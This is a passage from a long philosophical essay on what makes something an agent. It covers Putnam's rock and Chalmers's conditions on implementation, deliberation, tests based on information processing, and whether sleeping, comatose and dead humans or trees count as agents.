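Chalmers objects that the rock only happened to go through the sequence. To implement the machine, it must be true that whenever the rock is in state a, it will go on to b. But if a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that has no label. A machine's rule also covers states that it never enters on a particular run. If the rule includes "C is followed by D", then the rock must be such that it would have gone to D if it had been in C, and Putnam's labels don't ensure this. Another possible objection is that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is not a real physical state, but Chalmers doesn't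 rely on it because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would support it.

### How the reply has to be strengthened

Chalmers shows that a rock could meet both requirements. It needs a "clock", a part that runs through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a "dial", a part that stays in whichever state somebody puts it in. Radioactive decay might serve as the clock and a mark on the surface as the dial.

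Suppose the machine alternates between A and B, but if it were in C, it would go to D and stay there. We label the ticks of the clock A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is in position 1, and C, D, D, D and so on when it is in position 2. So if the rock had been in C, it would have gone to D. Chalmers concludes that anything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs. He thinks such automata are the wrong kind of machine for describing a mind, since each consists of a few fixed sequences.

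Adding inputs makes the requirement much harder to meet. The woman's next action depends on whether a neighbour tells her that the distant shop is shut, but the rock's clock runs the same way whatever anyone says. Putnam accepted that his result did not extend to every object once inputs and outputs mattered. He claimed instead that any object with a given pattern of inputs and outputs implements every automaton with that pattern.

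Chalmers finds that this is nearly true. Consider a machine that outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another that tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, we can label its states so that it implements the second. By the same reasoning, anything that behaved exactly like the woman and kept a record of everything it perceived would count as comparing options however it worked, so looking inside it would tell us almost nothing more than watching its behavior.

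To avoid this, Chalmers requires a machine's states to have parts. In a *combinatorial state automaton*, a state is a list of values, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], and a rule determines each part's next value from the present values of the others and the inputs. An object implements the automaton only if each part corresponds to a separate region of it and the regions affect one another according to the rule. The regions must follow the rule for every combination of values, including those that never occur.

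Suppose, very crudely, that one region of the woman's brain holds her estimate for powdered milk, another holds her estimate for the walk, and a third holds her plan. The estimates are 6 and 5, so she plans to go to the corner. If a surgeon raised the second estimate to 7 without changing the first, her plan would have to change. If we label the surface, middle and core of a rock in the same way, we have no reason to expect the core's "plan" to change when we warm the middle.

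An object that doesn't compare options could still be labeled as running the computation if every region recorded the previous state of all the regions, because each new combination would then leave its own record, which could be given a label. But with three regions, each region's record would triple in length at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, and Chalmers points out that the object would soon be larger than the known universe.

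### How far the reply goes

Chalmers's conditions rule out the rock implementing any complicated decision procedure, without mentioning people. He admits that they are imperfect, since the impossibly large cheat still satisfies them. He suggests that a further condition might require each step to have a uniform cause, but he doesn't work this out. The conditions may also be too strict, since a computer can move a stored value from one place in its memory to another. A brain that spread both estimates over the same neurons would raise a similar problem.

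Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, returns to a weaker version of Putnam's claim, on which every open system, over a limited time, implements the *trace* of an automaton, the series of states it goes through on one run. This may be a serious challenge to theories of consciousness, because it seems odd that what a person feels now should depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. It is less of a problem for theories of agency, because saying that the woman compared two shops partly means that she would have chosen the other one if it had looked better, so a system that only goes through the same series of states hasn't made a decision.

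A larger difficulty is that the conditions stop complicated algorithms from turning up everywhere, but not simple ones. A lake might have two outlets, 3 and 4 metres above its bed. As the lake fills, water leaves by the lower outlet. If somebody raised that outlet to 5 metres, water would leave by the other. The lake has separate parts with the right counterfactuals, so it implements the rule "compare two numbers and act on the lower". If the 2009 definition requires nothing more, the lake is an agent.

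The commenter's consequentialist agent is a better candidate. The woman's estimate for the walk is about fresh milk that she doesn't yet have and may never get. Nothing in the lake, including the height of an outlet, corresponds to what the water will do downstream. Requiring predicted consequences therefore excludes the lake, but the theorist needs an account of what makes one state a prediction of another. Chalmers's conditions don't provide one, because they concern how the parts of a system affect one another, not what those parts are about.

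The conditions don't identify preferences either. Suppose the woman's plan always follows whichever region is more active. We can label high activity "good", so that she picks the best option, or "bad", so that she picks the worst, and both labellings satisfy the conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same reversal of signs in behaviour, and looking inside her doesn't remove it. It matters less here because she compares two options on either labelling, so the theorist can know that she is an agent before knowing what she wants.

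The number of agents in a system may also be uncertain. The philosopher Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. Chalmers accepts something similar, as when one computer runs two programs, and suggests attributing a mind to a system together with a particular automaton. On this view, a system may implement more than one agent, but a rock should implement none.

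### Interpretations that grow

In the 2009 thread, one participant made an argument like Putnam's. Rocks exchange heat and electrons with their surroundings, and there is almost certainly some way to decode this activity into any pattern one likes. Barta replied that to read a computation into random events, an interpreter must add new data to the decoding for each event, so a model that describes the rock as a computer is always longer than one that doesn't.

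This seems right for Putnam's original labels. If the rock's stages follow no simple order, someone has to list which physical states count as a and which as b, and the list gets longer every minute. For a desktop computer, the rule "high voltage means 1" keeps working.

But a rock with a clock doesn't need a growing list. An interpreter can use the single instruction "read the clock, run the automaton for that many steps, and give the rock the resulting label", which is the same length after a million steps as after ten. This interpretation is bad because the interpreter does all the computing and the rock contributes only the time. Length is therefore an unreliable guide to whether an interpretation is good, and the theorist should also count the work the interpreter does.

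Barta's criterion does better when inputs are unpredictable. Suppose the woman hears the answer to one yes-or-no question each minute, such as whether a certain shop is open. The rock doesn't respond to the answers, so an interpreter who wants to read her decisions into it must add at least one bit to the reading every minute. Decoding her brain might require a code of a million bits, but the same code should work for tomorrow's questions. The two readings therefore differ in whether they keep growing. The rock's is much shorter at first and becomes longer only after about a million minutes, or nearly two years.

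That also avoids an arbitrary limit on length. In a related discussion, someone suggested rejecting any interpretation longer than the algorithm it claims to find, and a critic objected that this creates an unreasonable jump at the cut-off. A test based on growth has no such jump. In practice the contrast may be less sharp, because brains change with age and experience, so the code for reading one would presumably need occasional updates.

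Barta proposed another test, that a computer should be able to change somebody's beliefs about the answer to a problem. Nobody can learn from a rock that 8,051 is 83 × 97, because anyone who labels the rock correctly has already worked it out. But Barta still counted rocks as agents under the definitions in the thread, for the same reason as planets. A participant in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes the related point that the computation supposedly done by popping corn is an interpretation that has no effects. The woman's comparison, by contrast, helps to cause the walk.

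### Deliberation and habit

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) gives a stricter version of the choice-algorithm definition. Under this definition, an agent must be able to model the world, use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility.

In their example, someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus weighs the exercise against the risk of getting wet. To compare the options, the agent needs a separate copy of its model for each action it considers. A brain or an ordinary computer can make these copies easily, but quantum mechanics forbids perfect copying of an unknown quantum state. Adlam and colleagues argue that a purely quantum system therefore could not meet the first two conditions, and that the linearity of quantum dynamics would prevent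 it from meeting the third. If they are right, the definition excludes some systems on purely physical grounds. This argument doesn't exclude rocks, which are large enough to behave classically.

They chose these conditions because they want to study "the kind of agency that we ourselves manifest in everyday deliberation", though they allow that biologists and computer scientists use looser notions. This seems to measure agency on the anthropomorphic scale that Nesov wanted to avoid, but the conditions concern models, copies and expected utilities, and a machine or an alien could meet them. A theory can take its idea of agency from human beings as long as human beings could still fail its test.

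Humans might well fail this test much of the time. The woman may compare two shops, but she doesn't compare ways of putting on her coat, and she steps onto the kerb while thinking about something else. On a normal day she probably goes to her usual shop without considering any other. Adlam and colleagues grant that people rarely calculate and are not perfectly rational. They reply that the third condition requires only that an agent be able to choose the best action, not that it always does.

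This reply makes agency a property of the person rather than of each thing she does. That seems reasonable, because she can still compare her habits with alternatives. If her usual shop is shut, she starts to consider others, and many of her habits began as choices she no longer needs to repeat. But if the ability to compare options is enough for agency, the theorist must explain what it is to have that ability while not using it.

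It is also unclear whether flexible animals represent goals in the way the definition suggests. El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) found that brain activity in mice tracked the animals' progress through a task, which Rajcic and Søgaard take to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. The finding is a reason not to assume that a brain contains a list of outcomes with a number beside each, but it doesn't show that mice, let alone people, never compare options.

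### A table with the same behaviour

Suppose somebody replaced the woman's brain with a machine containing a table of what she would do in every situation. Her behaviour would stay the same, but the machine would find the line for her current situation and carry out the instruction without comparing two shops.

Adlam and colleagues argue that such a table would not work for realistic agents. Even if only 100 yes-or-no facts mattered, the table would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. A system with a smaller table would have to choose actions in new situations based on similar old ones, and would go wrong whenever two facts combined in an unexpected way. They conclude that a system that succeeds across many situations must in effect predict the result of each action.

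This is convincing as a claim about creatures of limited size. It explains why we should expect to find a model inside anything that handles new situations as well as a person does. But it doesn't show that a complete table would compare options. The table needs to store only the best action for each situation, so it can leave out how good the other actions would have been.

The table is therefore not an agent under the choice-algorithm definition, provided that we use Chalmers's stricter account of implementation. If we use his simpler automata instead, a large enough table might well count as implementing the woman's algorithm. Orseau and colleagues' comparison of explanations counts the table as an agent, because it considers only behaviour.

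Both verdicts have something in their favour. A shopkeeper who dealt with the table every day would have no reason to treat it differently from the woman. But the table's entries fit together as the pursuit of milk only because its maker compared options when filling them in, or because of an astonishing coincidence, so any comparing took place in the maker rather than in the table. Adlam and colleagues accept that the distinction comes in degrees, since a system that models its surroundings also relies on similarities to past cases. Many real brains and neural networks presumably lie between a table and a planner.

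### Three orders of information processing

Someone who can't yet recognise a comparison of options inside a brain might start with something easier to measure, such as whether the way a system transforms its inputs changes over time. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) propose this test in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They argue that defining agency by behaviour is circular, because it infers agency from behaviour and so makes behaviour the mark of agency.

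Their hierarchy has three classes. If I is the input, R the response and ε random noise, then:

- Class I systems react without memory: R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t), where the multiplier α doesn't depend on the input. Kagan and colleagues include simple reflexes.
- Class II systems have memory but follow a fixed rule T: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). One suggested example is a form of blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they are not aware of seeing.
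- Class III systems change their own rule in the light of their past responses: Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ), where G determines how the rule changes.

Kagan and colleagues claim that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. A system belongs to the highest class that any of its processes reaches, so a person with reflexes can still be in Class III.

They simulated one system of each class. The first was a thermostatic switch, and the second a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it. The third was a memristor with an added mechanism that slowly adjusted its sensitivity and baseline according to its recent activity. They plotted output against input, where a loop indicates memory. They also estimated the sensitivity, or gain, in a moving four-second window and measured how far the output lagged behind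 the input.

| System | Output plotted against input | Gain over time | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostatic switch | Two fixed levels of gain, no loop | Constant | Zero |
| Memristor | A loop that repeats exactly | Settles to a constant | Small and fixed |
| Adaptive memristor | A loop that gradually shifts | Rises as the input speeds up | Grows steadily |

The measures clearly distinguish the three simulations, as expected, since the simulations were built to differ in these ways. It is less clear that the measures capture a step towards agency. The simulated thermostat switches on and off at fixed times, whatever its input, so it isn't much like a real thermostat, which responds to room temperature. Kagan and colleagues also put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, though the two are normally the same thing. They argue that behaviour is a poor guide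 by appealing to the intuition that a thermostat is not a true agent, but a theory should let us check intuitions of that kind.

The boundary between Classes II and III depends on how we write the equations. The adaptive memristor changes its sensitivity, but according to equations that never change. If we count the sensitivity as part of its internal state, like the memory of an ordinary memristor, the whole device follows a fixed rule and belongs in Class II. The same is true of a brain if fixed physical laws govern how it learns.

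A rock can also meet the formula for Class III. When water freezes in a crack and widens it, the crack can hold more water, so the next frost has a larger effect at the same temperature. The rock's response has changed the rule for its later responses. Kagan and colleagues did not test rocks or trees, though they mention that many solids show loops of the kind that indicate memory. The condition is only supposed to be necessary, so a rock that meets it is not a counterexample. But then the condition can't exclude the rock. The adaptive memristor also meets the condition easily, although it compares no options.

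### Reading goals from a network

Some researchers have tried to detect goals from the internal states of artificial neural networks, which are much easier to inspect than brains. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained classifiers on the internal activity of networks that had learned from either sparse or dense feedback. Xu and Rivera took sparse feedback to correspond to goal-directedness, and hoped to recognise goal-directedness from the activity alone.

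Rajcic and Søgaard object that researchers using such methods start with common examples of goal-directed systems and hope that the classifier will generalise from them. Someone must first choose and label the examples. A theorist who chose waking humans and rocks would get a classifier that separates them, but might learn nothing about why they differ, and how it classified a tree would depend on which features of the examples it had learned.

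Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then used a second classifier to predict from each network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. The result is weak evidence for such a broad claim. A network that sorts points into two groups hardly has a goal to find, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure may lie in the classifier. Watching how the networks sorted some points should have been enough to tell which task each had learned.

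Another of their objections is harder to answer. A mouse may be looking for cheese but be aware only of looking for something yellow. Its brain then contains "yellow", and its surroundings make cheese its goal. If so, a complete map of the brain could show that the mouse is comparing routes without showing what it hopes to find.

### Which of the three compares options

The rock is not an agent by the choice-algorithm definition, as long as implementing an algorithm requires separate parts that would affect one another in the right way. Putnam's labels don't meet that requirement, and anyone who interprets the rock as making a decision has to make that decision themselves. The rock may still implement some very simple automata, so the definition must also require more than comparing two quantities.

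Whether the tree counts as an agent depends on how much more the definition requires. A tree that puts more growth into its better-lit branches compares options on a loose reading, since different parts compete, as in the lake, and the outcome depends on which is ahead. If an agent must also predict what each option would lead to, the tree probably fails. Dropping its leaves before winter doesn't require foresight, because shortening days can trigger this without anything in the tree representing what would happen if it kept them. Biologists could in principle discover that trees do make such predictions, and we would then have to change our verdict.

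A waking human passes this test, at least when she deliberates. The evidence is indirect, because nobody has found the algorithm in a brain and checked it against Chalmers's conditions. Adlam and colleagues cite experiments in which people felt most in control when different actions led to different results. Other experiments they cite link this feeling to a part of the frontal cortex involved in selecting actions. The woman can also report which shops she considered, and will change her plan if someone corrects one of her estimates. That is good evidence that she compares options, though it doesn't show which physical states in her brain are the estimates.

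## Sleeping, unconscious and dead humans

When the woman who ran out of milk is in dreamless sleep, she is not comparing shops, and her brain holds no plan that would change if a surgeon altered one of her estimates. If being an agent meant making such a comparison, she would stop being an agent every night and become one again each morning. A theorist who finds this absurd has to identify something that she keeps while she sleeps, but a person who died a few minutes ago may still have it too.

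### A death in 3000 BC

A participant in the 2009 exchange separated power from preference using the case of someone who has just died and can never affect the world again. The death was set in 3000 BC to exclude medical miracles. The participant argued that, from the outside, this person is no different from a tree and has the same power to bring things about. But "they hardly have the same preference", so the difference must lie mainly in their internal structure.

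The tree does more than the corpse, since it grows and turns its leaves to the light while the corpse only cools and decays. This difference strengthens the argument, because an observer who went by power alone would have to rank the tree above the corpse, even though the corpse's brain still holds traces of whom the person loved and what he was planning to do.

According to a reply in the exchange, it can be useful to attribute a preference to someone even when it can have no effect, because the predictably impossible sometimes becomes possible. A prisoner's wish to be outside may change nothing for years, but it matters when somebody leaves the door open.

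No one will revive the dead man in 3000 BC, but that is because of his surroundings, not his brain. In *What it is to die*, Gilmore imagines that he falls into an icy lake in 2020 and that his great-grandfather fell into another in 1920. The two are atom-for-atom duplicates, their vital processes have stopped, and only technology from after the 1970s could restart them. Gilmore argues that we can't say his great-grandfather died in the lake and he did not, because nothing inside them differs. In the same way, the lack of hospitals in 3000 BC affects what the dead man can still bring about, but not what he prefers.

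The commenter who defined an agent as an algorithm that compares options answered that a dead person no longer runs the algorithm, though somebody could in theory retrieve it until the brain decays. This is probably true, but it doesn't settle whether the corpse is an agent. The sleeping woman isn't running the algorithm either, and if she is still an agent because it remains in her brain, the same reasoning seems to apply to the corpse.

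### Three ways to judge an inactive system

A theorist could judge a system by its present behaviour, by what it would do in other circumstances, or by the structure stored inside it, and these criteria give quite different results.

| System | Present behaviour | Other circumstances | Stored structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper | Not an agent, apart from breathing and the like | Agent, because a noise would wake her | Agent |
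| Coma patient | Not an agent | Agent if time or treatment would bring her round | Agent unless the injury destroyed the structure |
| Fresh corpse | Not an agent | Agent if the circumstances include repair of the brain | Agent until the brain decays |
| Tree | Agent if growing towards light is enough | Agent if the circumstances include somebody rebuilding it | Depends on whether its machinery for growth stores goals |

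If we judge agency by present behaviour, a tree ranks above a sleeping human. Aristotle rejected a similar view, that a builder is able to build only while he is building. On that view, the builder would lose his skill whenever he stopped working, and it would be unclear how he regained it so quickly.

A defender could stretch "present" to cover a whole week, so that the woman counts as an agent even while she sleeps, because she shops, argues and makes plans during that week. But if she died on Sunday evening, her corpse would count too, because she would have done nearly as much that week. A window short enough to exclude the corpse would also exclude anyone who has been in a coma for a year.

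In the definition of an agent as a system that acts in pursuit of goals, "acts" can describe what the system generally does, not only what it is doing now. Similarly, "she plays the violin" is still true while she sleeps, although "she is playing the violin" is not. After she dies, we say that she played it. On this reading, sleeping people are agents and dead people are not, but the grammar doesn't explain what physical difference between them justifies the distinction.

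### Seeds, water bears and rotifers

Some organisms can shut down almost completely and start again, which biologists call *cryptobiosis*. *Moss survival through in situ cryptobiosis after six centuries of glacier burial* uses the term for a reversible state with no metabolism at all, unlike hibernation and other kinds of dormancy, in which metabolism is low but measurable. A sleeping human's metabolism is far too active for sleep to count as cryptobiosis.

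*A novel nematode species from the Siberian permafrost shares adaptive mechanisms* lists some of the longest known cases of dormancy. A lotus seed from an ancient lake germinated after 1,000 to 1,500 years. The records for nematodes, which are small worms, were 25.5 years in frozen moss and 39 years in a dried plant specimen. Bdelloid rotifers are a better comparison for agency because they have nerves and muscles, although each has only about a thousand cells. According to *Back to the roots, desiccation and radiation resistances are ancestral characters*, they can dry out at any stage of life, then resume activity and reproduction when water returns.

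Biologists can't prove that nothing happens in a dried animal. Gilmore cites a method in which researchers feed an organism radioactively labelled glucose and look for the carbon dioxide it gives off. The method can detect metabolism at 0.01 per cent of the normal rate, but researchers have detected none in dried nematodes.

Gilmore concludes that a tardigrade (water bear) in this state is neither alive nor dead. On this view, being alive means undergoing vital processes such as metabolism, while dying means losing the capacity for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) instead proposes calling anything with the capacity "alive" and anything using it "vital". The disagreement is partly about words, since both accept that the tardigrade has a capacity that it isn't using and that a dead one lacks.

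The same distinction would help with the sleeping woman if somebody could define a capacity. Gilmore compares a cryptobiotic organism to a car that is switched off, and a dead one to a car that is broken. Suppose a bacterium is frozen, and its chromosome and many of its proteins then break into pieces. Before the damage, it would have resumed normal activity when thawed, but now it would decompose. Gilmore says that it died when the damage occurred, even though advanced technology could presumably put every molecule back. So an organism can lose a capacity even when recovery is still physically possible. Gilmore admits to having no further definition of the capacity, only examples and conditions that a definition would have to meet.

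### The sleeping pianist

Philosophers who study human abilities draw a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), which credits it to Honoré and Mele, describes a trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a racquet and ball. She has the *specific* ability to serve. If she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she has only the *general* ability. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) quotes Mele's remark that he is able to golf but not just now, because he is in his office, which is too small for a golf course.

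A sleeping pianist seems to have the general ability to play without the opportunity to use it. Schwarz's *General ability as generic ability?* discusses a pianist who is locked in a cell with no piano, and describes a general ability, roughly, as having the internal constitution that an action requires. The sleeping pianist's case is different because sleep changes her internal state, so the theorist has to decide whether being awake is part of her constitution or one of her circumstances.

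Kadri Vihvelin's account of ability suggests one answer. She points out that an accomplished pianist who is unconscious during surgery has not forgotten how to play. A *narrow ability*, in Vihvelin's terms, is something a person can do because of her internal constitution, so two people who are exactly alike inside have the same narrow abilities. Someone who lacks a narrow ability at one time may still have the general ability, because she has the narrow one at most other times. A pianist who sleeps for eight hours a day and is awake for the other sixteen therefore has the general ability to play even while she is asleep.

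Unfortunately, a pianist who died an hour ago also has the general ability to play, if the other times that count are those of her life so far. If future times must also count, a woman who dies in her sleep had already lost her abilities when she fell asleep. Kittle assumes that anyone with a general ability is alive. That is reasonable in a theory of abilities, but here it would assume the result we want the theory to explain, that dead humans are not agents.

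Defining agents as things that have abilities would also be circular, because the Encyclopedia's entry on abilities defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. The entry counts the fragility of a glass as a disposition, a different kind of power that doesn't require an agent.

On one popular analysis, which avoids the word "agent", someone can do a thing if she would do it if she tried. The Encyclopedia reports a counterexample from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, in which a man has a pathological aversion to some red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't choose to. Similarly, a coma patient with healthy muscles might well sit up if she tried, but she can't try. The analysis works even less well for a corpse. Any situation in which the dead man tries to sit up is presumably one in which he is alive and would succeed, so the analysis counts him as able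 to sit up.

A disposition can be present even when something prevents it from showing. In another of the Encyclopedia's examples, a glass stuffed with packing material is still fragile although it won't break when struck. An anaesthetic is plausibly like the packing material. Reversing a further example gives a steel cup that would turn to glass just before anything hit it. The cup would break, but it isn't fragile now, because the transformation would give it a property it lacks. A machine that turned a tree into a planner would likewise give the tree a property it lacks. It is harder to say whether repairing a dead brain removes an obstacle, like taking out the packing, or creates something new.

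### Weighing the circumstances

The participant who described the death in 3000 BC noticed this difficulty. In some circumstances the dead person recovers and carries on, but in others something turns the tree into an optimiser, meaning a system that steers the world towards what it prefers. Far fewer circumstances, "in some sense", transform the tree than revive the person. A living person also acts as an optimiser in far more circumstances than a dead one does. This ranks the living first, then the dead and then trees, but it doesn't establish where agency ends.

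Even the order depends on how we count possible circumstances. Suppose a theorist lists four things that might happen to a corpse: relatives bury it, burn it, leave it alone, or find a surgeon who repairs it. The corpse becomes active in one case out of four. If the theorist lists 97 different surgeons separately, it becomes active in 97 cases out of 100. Since the possible circumstances are endless, the theorist needs a measure, a rule that gives each set of circumstances a weight. Jaster's theory of ability, as the Encyclopedia describes it, requires success in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which someone intends to do a thing, so the theorist must also determine which situations are relevant and how to weigh them.

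One measure is the likelihood of recovery. *The Death of Death*, an essay from the emerging-technology think tank IEET, uses it to compare sleepers with people frozen after death. Sleepers are very likely to wake as their former selves, and some patients with hypothermia have fully recovered, but when the essay was written, nobody had ever seen a frozen mammal reconstituted.

These differences may matter a great deal to a relative deciding what to do, but the likelihood of becoming active again depends on the surroundings as much as on the person. Gilmore imagines an organism in cryptobiosis on a ledge below a cliff. A uranium atom in the rock decays by chance and dislodges a block that will certainly crush the organism a few seconds later. As soon as the atom decays, the organism has no chance of becoming active again, though its own condition hasn't changed. If we judged agency by this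 likelihood, a woman asleep under a cracking roof beam would stop being an agent before the beam hit her.

Another measure gives more weight to smaller physical changes. A noise is enough to wake a sleeper, whereas a corpse might need repairs to billions of cells. But the physical size of a change is a poor guide to how much it contributes to a system's goals. *Various meanings of death*, from Cryonics Archive, which favours freezing the dead, describes patients whom doctors cooled to 18°C, and in one case to 9°C. The electrical activity of their brains stopped, and they recovered without neurological harm. Warming a 70-kilogram body from 18°C to 37°C takes roughly 4.7 million joules, enough to bring about 14 litres of tap water to the boil, but the heat does not affect whether the patient wakes up wanting milk or wanting to see her children. A short line of text typed into a delivery robot,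 however, can give it a new destination.

### How much has to come from outside

A possible repair is to measure that contribution directly. Given the easiest way to get a system to pursue goals, the measure would be how much of the information about those goals has to come from outside the system. This is a reconstruction, and nobody in the 2009 exchange proposed it.

An alarm clock doesn't supply a sleeper's goals. It makes the same noise for everyone, but one sleeper gets up to buy milk and another to feed a horse, so the difference must come from the sleepers. A surgeon who repaired the brain of someone who had just died would need vast general knowledge about brains, but could use the same textbook for every patient and would have to guess only at what the damage had erased. An engineer who modified a tree so that it could shop would have to supply the whole idea of shopping.

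To put this as a formula, let G be the goals that the system ends up pursuing, X a complete physical description of the system beforehand, and M the manual that the repairer uses on everybody. If K is the length of the shortest description, the share that comes from outside is

K(G | X, M) / K(G | M),

where the symbols after the bar stand for what the repairer already has. Suppose that it takes 1,000 bits to specify what the woman wants, and that an hour after her death 50 of those bits are beyond recovery.

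| System | Bits about the goals from outside | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeper | 0 | 0% |
| Fresh corpse | 50 | 5% |
| Ashes | 1,000 | 100% |
| Tree turned into a shopper | 1,000 | 100% |

The numbers are invented, but the ratio doesn't depend on where the system is or on how many surgeons the theorist lists. The ratio also helps distinguish the sleeper from a fertilised egg, which will also act if we wait long enough. The sleeper already contains her affection for particular people and her taste for fresh milk. The egg may contain the beginnings of hunger and a preference for warmth, but nearly everything else must come from years of experience. This difference is a reason, within the theory, to treat eight hours of sleep differently from several years of growth.

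However, a rock can score as well as a sleeping human if we count only the information about the goal that comes from outside. An engineer could build a machine that scans any object, attaches a computer and motors to it, and makes the result defend the object's exact shape. The machine follows the same manual for every rock, and each rock supplies the details of its own shape, so hardly any information about the goal comes from outside. To exclude the rock, we also have to count outside information about the means of pursuing goals. The engineer's machine supplies the rock's whole planner, whereas an alarm clock only wakes a sleeper who already has one. A fresh corpse also scores fairly well by this standard, provided that the surgeon restores the brain's own wiring instead of copying a standard planner out of the textbook.

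The tree is harder to dismiss. The engineer who made it a shopper chose an end that had nothing to do with trees. Another engineer might ask only what the tree's roots, shoots and leaves already promote, and would find that they help it get light and water and produce seeds. Those ends, and the tree's present means of reaching them, come from the tree itself. The repair shows that shopping is not one of the tree's ends, but whether the tree pursues ends of its own depends on what counts as pursuit, which was the original dispute about trees.

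Another problem is that the ratio would be just as low for a disk holding a perfect scan of the woman's brain, if the scan were detailed enough to run on a computer. Yet few people would call a disk on a shelf an agent. A low ratio seems to show that a system contains an agent's goals and the plan of its machinery, but not that it is an agent.

### Information-theoretic death

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle developed the idea of stored structure into a criterion of death. In *Information-Theoretic Death*, he counts a person as dead when the structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that they cannot be recovered even in principle. He first published the criterion in 1992 in a paper defending cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine will revive them. The original wording also mentioned hopes and dreams, which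 are closer to what a theory of preference needs.

Merkle compares a person to a computer that falls from a window. The computer stops working, but its memory survives as a magnetic pattern on the disk, and with enough effort somebody could repair the computer. Burning the disk and stirring the ashes would destroy the pattern for good. For the same reason, Merkle's example of information-theoretic death is someone who has a heart attack and is then cremated.

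The phrase "in principle" makes the criterion independent of the date, which suits the case from 3000 BC. The criterion still depends on the laws of physics, and Merkle concedes that certain kinds of time travel, if possible, could reverse even this sort of death.

Merkle notes that scientists can still identify neurons and synapses several hours after the heart stops, and infers that information-theoretic death takes at least that long. That may be right, but nobody can yet read even a healthy person's preferences from her synapses, so a recognisable synapse is only indirect evidence that her preferences survive. Merkle also thinks the survival of these structures suggests that medicine will one day revive such people. That is a much bigger step, because information can survive in a body that nobody can restore.

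Information-theoretic death is also a poor way to separate agents from non-agents. Gilmore's damaged bacterium would still count as recoverable if we could work out from its fragments how they had fitted together, yet it would rot if somebody thawed it. Similarly, Merkle's computer computes nothing while it lies on the pavement, even if its disk is intact.

A better test is whether a system would resume pursuing its goals without outside repair. The sleeping woman needs at most a noise to wake her. An anaesthetised patient needs the drug to wear off, and a patient cooled for surgery needs warmth and circulation. A coma patient may need months of healing, but she remains an agent if her own body does the healing. If her injury destroyed the structures that held her goals, she is not an agent, even though she is alive. A fresh corpse is not an agent because somebody else would have to rebuild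 its damaged cells, though it may contain a nearly complete record of an agent. Someone whose heart stopped a minute ago, and who needs only something to pump their blood, is still an agent.

The line between restarting the circulation and rebuilding the brain may not fall at an exact minute, because cells take time to fail. Oxygen and warmth also come from outside the body, as repairs do, so the theorist has to explain why they don't count as repairs. The best answer is probably that a healthy waking person needs them too.

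### What the other tests imply

Most of the proposed tests of agency were not designed with sleepers or corpses in mind.

| Test | Dormant human | Dead human |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-based against mechanical explanation | "Lies still and breathes" covers a single night, so she counts as an agent only over a longer record. | "Cools and decays" does better than any goal. |
| Changing the effects of behaviour | She adapts after she wakes, so she is an agent if the experiment lasts that long. | The body never adapts, so it is not an agent. |
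| MacDermott and colleagues' MEG score | Her score depends on the list of actions, as the stone's does. | The score depends on the list of actions in the same way. |
| Return to a target | Her body recovers its normal temperature after a chill, but she makes no progress towards milk. | The body tends towards decay from many starting states, much as the ball rolls to the bottom of the valley. |
| Self-maintenance | She passes because her lungs and kidneys still regulate her exchanges with her surroundings. | The body fails because this regulation has stopped. |
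| Effect of information on viability | A sleeper scores above zero because she still responds to cold. | The score is about zero because no response helps to preserve the body. |
| Choice algorithm | She is not running it in deep sleep, but could run it again without repair. | The brain is not running it and could not start again without repair. |

Self-maintenance is the only one of these tests that a sleeper clearly passes, and her passing it has little to do with her goals. Gilmore describes a patient after brain death, the irreversible loss of all brain function. A ventilator blows air into her lungs, but her heart beats without artificial stimulation, her wounds heal and her body fights off infection. By the self-maintenance test, much of her still behaves like an agent, although she will never again want anything. Her condition is almost the reverse of that of the person in 3000 BC,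 whose brain still held his preferences after his body had stopped.

### Whether a dead person's preferences still count

Suppose the woman asks her sister to bring up her children, the sister promises to, and the woman then dies and is cremated. Her ashes are not an agent by any of these tests. But few people would think that the cremation ended the sister's promise, or that preserving the woman's brain would have made it last longer.

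Philosophers disagree about why a deathbed promise matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on death, Thomas Nagel considers breaking one an injury to the dead person. Ernest Partridge objects that events after a person's death cannot alter any moment of her life, and that thwarting a desire harms someone only if she still has the desire at the time. George Pitcher answers that if people slander a woman after her death, it was already true during her life that her reputation would suffer. He thinks this made her worse off while she was alive and cared about her reputation.

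Derek Parfit distinguished desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that are not. A craving for tea gives a person no reason to make some after the craving has passed. But a mother who wants her children to be happy wants them to be happy even when she is no longer there to want it.

None of these arguments depends on whether the desire still exists as a pattern of synapses. Pitcher's argument requires only that the woman once had the desire. A preserved brain might help her sister find out what she wanted, if anybody could read it, but a letter would also help. The participant who wanted to preserve preferences that have lost their power therefore doesn't have to show that a corpse is an agent. Showing that a tree is an agent also wouldn't prove that anyone ought to give it what it prefers.

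## Does the line depend on who draws it?

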